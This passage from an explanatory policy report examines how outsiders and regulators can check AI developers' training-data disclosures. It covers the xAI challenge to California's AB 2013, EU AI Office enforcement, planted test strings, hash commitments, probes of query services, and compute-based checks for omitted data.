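
A hosted query service reveals the least, because people outside the company see only answers about texts they already have. It doesn't help people who don't know what to search for.

| Form of access | What outsiders see | Estimated cost | Best suited to |
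|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for a regulator | Totals and general descriptions | $5,000 | Comparing developers and deciding which to investigate |
| Secure room | Any text the auditor selects | $96,000 | Bias, safety filters, planted documents |
| Court-ordered inspection | Text and internal files relevant to the case | $256,000 | Disputes over particular works |
| Query service | Whether a text is in the corpus | $60,000 in the first year | Test questions, published works, personal data |

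These are rough estimates for the fictional developer. The first assumes two weeks of staff time at $60 an hour. The second assumes 1,600 hours at the same rate to read the 96,000 documents in the section on bias. An audit of a safety filter could cost much less, because the auditor might need only a few thousand documents. The third assumes that two lawyers and two technical experts work for four weeks at $400 an hour, which is more than a novelist could justify spending on one book. Most of the cost of the query service is for running a server all year at $6 an hour.

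### The case against compulsory disclosure

Some developers object even to a short public summary. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing the law against the company.

xAI argues that the law takes its property, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the company's claim that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI told the court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap".

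The argument has some force because the law also covers models released before it existed, when companies could reasonably expect to keep their data secret. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published very general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why a similar summary would expose its own secrets.

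xAI also argues that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. The speech claim depends on which test the courts apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three.

| Test | What the government has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
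| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer*, for factual and uncontroversial commercial statements | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that he thought xAI had not yet shown it was likely to succeed on any of its three claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A consumer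 might want to know, for example, whether a model's training included certain medical data. On vagueness, he noted that xAI objected to the undefined word "dataset" but used it without difficulty in its own complaint.

Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. He thought the evidence might show that high-level summaries have little value for important consumer decisions.

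If California accepts vague summaries, it weakens xAI's trade secret claim but also its own argument that the law helps consumers. The existing summaries already give some support to xAI's claim that the law doesn't help consumers, because nobody could use them to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. A law that required a few precise facts with an obvious use, such as the last collection date for each source, would be easier to defend against both claims.

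xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and asked it on 18 November 2026 to reverse Bernal's decision. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

California says AB 2013 serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, compares the summaries the law requires to ingredient labels and wants the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. A group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This is true,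 but a summary that complies with the law can hide them too.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the ruling applies strict scrutiny, it would also endanger laws that make developers publish safety information, such as California's SB 53. A lawyer who filed a brief against xAI told Transformer that the courts would probably side with California.

Disclosing information only to a regulator avoids much of the trade secret problem, since competitors never see it. Sokhansanj describes both this and rules that let companies redact secrets from public documents as safety valves. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, such as data sources, rather than judgements, such as whether the data is biased.

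### What happened to food labels

S.T.O.P.'s comparison with ingredient labels is less reassuring than intended. Shen and colleagues use the history of American food labels to illustrate the enforcement gap, the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is accurate. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

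Private lawsuits filled little of the gap. Federal law lets competitors sue, but not consumers. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later.

Training data is harder to check than food, because a chemist can measure the vitamins in juice but someone with access to a model can't measure what was in its training corpus. AB 2013 makes no agency responsible for enforcing it. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few AI experts and recommend giving one agency the responsibility and enough resources, with penalties proportional to the violation.

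They also advise against requiring disclosures that nobody can verify, unless legislators create a way to verify them. This is no reason to drop questions about data workers' pay, for example. A regulator cannot work out wages from a model, but the workers know what they earned and can report a false statement.

Food companies also learned to disclose too much. After labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring it unnecessarily than for leaving it out. Google's California summary similarly states that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. A developer could go further and list every large public dataset, whether or not it used them. A novelist couldn't tell from such a list which datasets the developer had used.

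### The AI Office's first requests

The enforcement gap should be smaller in Europe, because one authority is responsible and has strong powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with European copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered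 informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security, outside evaluators' access and how they monitor the use of their models.

A company that does not answer the Commission's request can expect another and then a fine. But according to Euractiv, the requests on copyright seek explanations and missing documents, not the data itself. A developer that had published a complete but false summary and answered the informal questions would probably not have received a request. WilmerHale notes that the Commission does not plan to audit the content of training data, although it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel.

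### Complaints and reports from insiders

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the three ways to report violations that the AI Office published in summer 2026. The first is for companies that build products on someone else's model. They can complain about a false training summary, but they have to give their name, and the model's developer may be able to read the complaint. The second is open to the public but excludes the rules for general-purpose models, so a novelist cannot use it to report a false summary. The third lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

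Insiders are probably the best source of evidence about omissions, because an engineer may know about a collection that the company left off its list. A report does not prove anything by itself, but the AI Office can use it to decide which files to demand. Relying on insiders depends on luck, though, since somebody has to notice the omission and be willing to risk their job. If nobody reports anything, that is very weak evidence that the list is complete.

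Outsiders can sometimes notice that a list is implausibly short. In a copyright case against Meta, the company had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training data. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Such doubts can justify further questions, but they do not show which issues are missing.

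### Planting test documents

A newspaper that suspects a developer of collecting its articles can prepare a test before the next crawl.

1. It generates 1,000 random strings of letters, chooses one at random and keeps the other 999 secret.

2. It adds the chosen string to many of its web pages.

3. After the developer releases a model, the newspaper measures how probable the model finds each of the 1,000 strings.

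If the model had never trained on the chosen string, that string would rank first only once in 1,000 tests. Ranking first is therefore strong evidence that the pages were in the corpus. However, the developer may have collected the string from another site that had copied the newspaper's pages, so Shen and colleagues go too far in calling evidence from planted text "indisputable".

The test often misses use that did happen. The developer's filters may delete strings that look like gibberish, the model may not learn them, and many companies do not show customers the probabilities. Shen and colleagues say that researchers have not yet solved how to make the marks durable and easy to detect. Publishers can start planting strings now at almost no cost, but they should conclude nothing from a negative result.

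### Comparing the model with the declared data

Some false statements are easy to expose by using the model, which anyone can do today. Suppose the fictional developer declares that its newest text dates from March 2026. If the model can describe an event from June 2026 in detail without a search tool, the declaration is wrong or leaves something out.

A model that passes the test might still have trained on later text that it did not learn well. The test also works only for statements that predict how the model will behave. Shen and colleagues think that most of the facts AB 2013 requires, such as a range for the number of data points, are too general to check this way. To check whether a model trained on a particular document, investigators have to rely on membership inference, which is still unreliable.

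### Fixing the record before training

A developer can prove that it has not altered its manifest since a certain date by using a cryptographic commitment.

1. It computes a hash of each entry.

2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair, then repeats this until only one hash of 32 bytes is left.

3. It gives this final hash to a regulator before training starts.

4. If an auditor later asks about an entry, the developer hands over the entry and the hashes that connect it to the final one. The auditor repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches.

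To check one entry in a manifest of 40 billion, the auditor needs 36 connecting hashes, or 1,152 bytes, and learns almost nothing about the other entries. Developers could make these commitments now with ordinary software. A commitment shows that an entry was in the manifest when the developer committed to it, but not that the manifest was complete or that the developer trained on the data it describes.

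A proof of training data would go further by showing that every step of training used only the committed data. Shen and colleagues present this as a research direction, along with secure hardware that certifies which program ran on which data. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which they cite, reports flaws in a related method. Outsiders can get similar assurance about the small model OPEN-1B by replaying its training steps, but only because its developers published all the data.

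Even a perfect proof that a developer trained only on the listed data would not show where that data came from. Changing one word of a document changes its hash, so hashes cannot reveal that a listed document paraphrases an unlisted one. A developer could have a model rewrite a pirated novel, list the result as synthetic text and truthfully prove that it trained only on the listed data. An auditor would need records of the synthetic text's sources to discover this.

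### Testing a query service with 100 documents

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the fictional developer's query service gives honest answers. An auditor draws 100 documents at random from the training data in a secure room, with permission to use them for this test. Different people then submit them to the service from ordinary accounts, so that the developer cannot recognise the test. If the service falsely denies 5% of the documents in the corpus, the probability that it answers all 100 correctly is

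0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

The auditor would therefore almost certainly catch it. One false denial might be an honest error, for example if the service fails to match text that the developer has cleaned, so the auditor should ask for an explanation before alleging fraud. The test should also include newly written documents that cannot be in the corpus, because otherwise a service that always returned yes would pass.

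Rarer denials are much harder to detect. At a rate of 1%, 100 probes would miss them all 37% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching one. If the developer lied only about one collection of 10 million documents, 0.1% of the corpus, 100 random probes would miss the lie 90% of the time. An auditor who suspected that collection could take the probes from it instead and would catch the lie immediately.

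But if the developer had also removed the collection from the copy of the corpus in the secure room, no number of probes from that copy would reveal it.

### Why completeness is harder to prove

An auditor can more easily confirm that a developer used a listed document than that the list is complete. To check a listed document, the auditor can search the corpus for it or replay the training steps that used it. To check completeness, the auditor has to look for documents the developer has not mentioned. Shen and colleagues consider this very difficult for anyone who does not know which documents to test for.

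Totals can reveal a large omission. The *Model Documentation Form* gives the AI Office the number of parameters in a model, the amount of training data and the computation used for training. A common rule of thumb for ordinary language models is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

If the fictional developer's model has 70 billion parameters and trained once on the declared 6.5 trillion tokens, training should have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer reports 4.1 × 10²⁴, the difference would be enough to train on another 3.3 trillion tokens. The developer may have repeated some data or done a lot of reinforcement learning, but the AI Office would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

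This check would miss a smaller omission, even one that mattered greatly to rights holders. At 100,000 tokens per book, the 482,000 books in the *Bartz* settlement would come to about 48 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the fictional developer's corpus. The form requires only two significant figures, so the developer could leave out all of them and still truthfully report 6.5 trillion tokens. To find the omission, the AI Office would probably need either a report from an insider or both the developer's download records and its list of training data.
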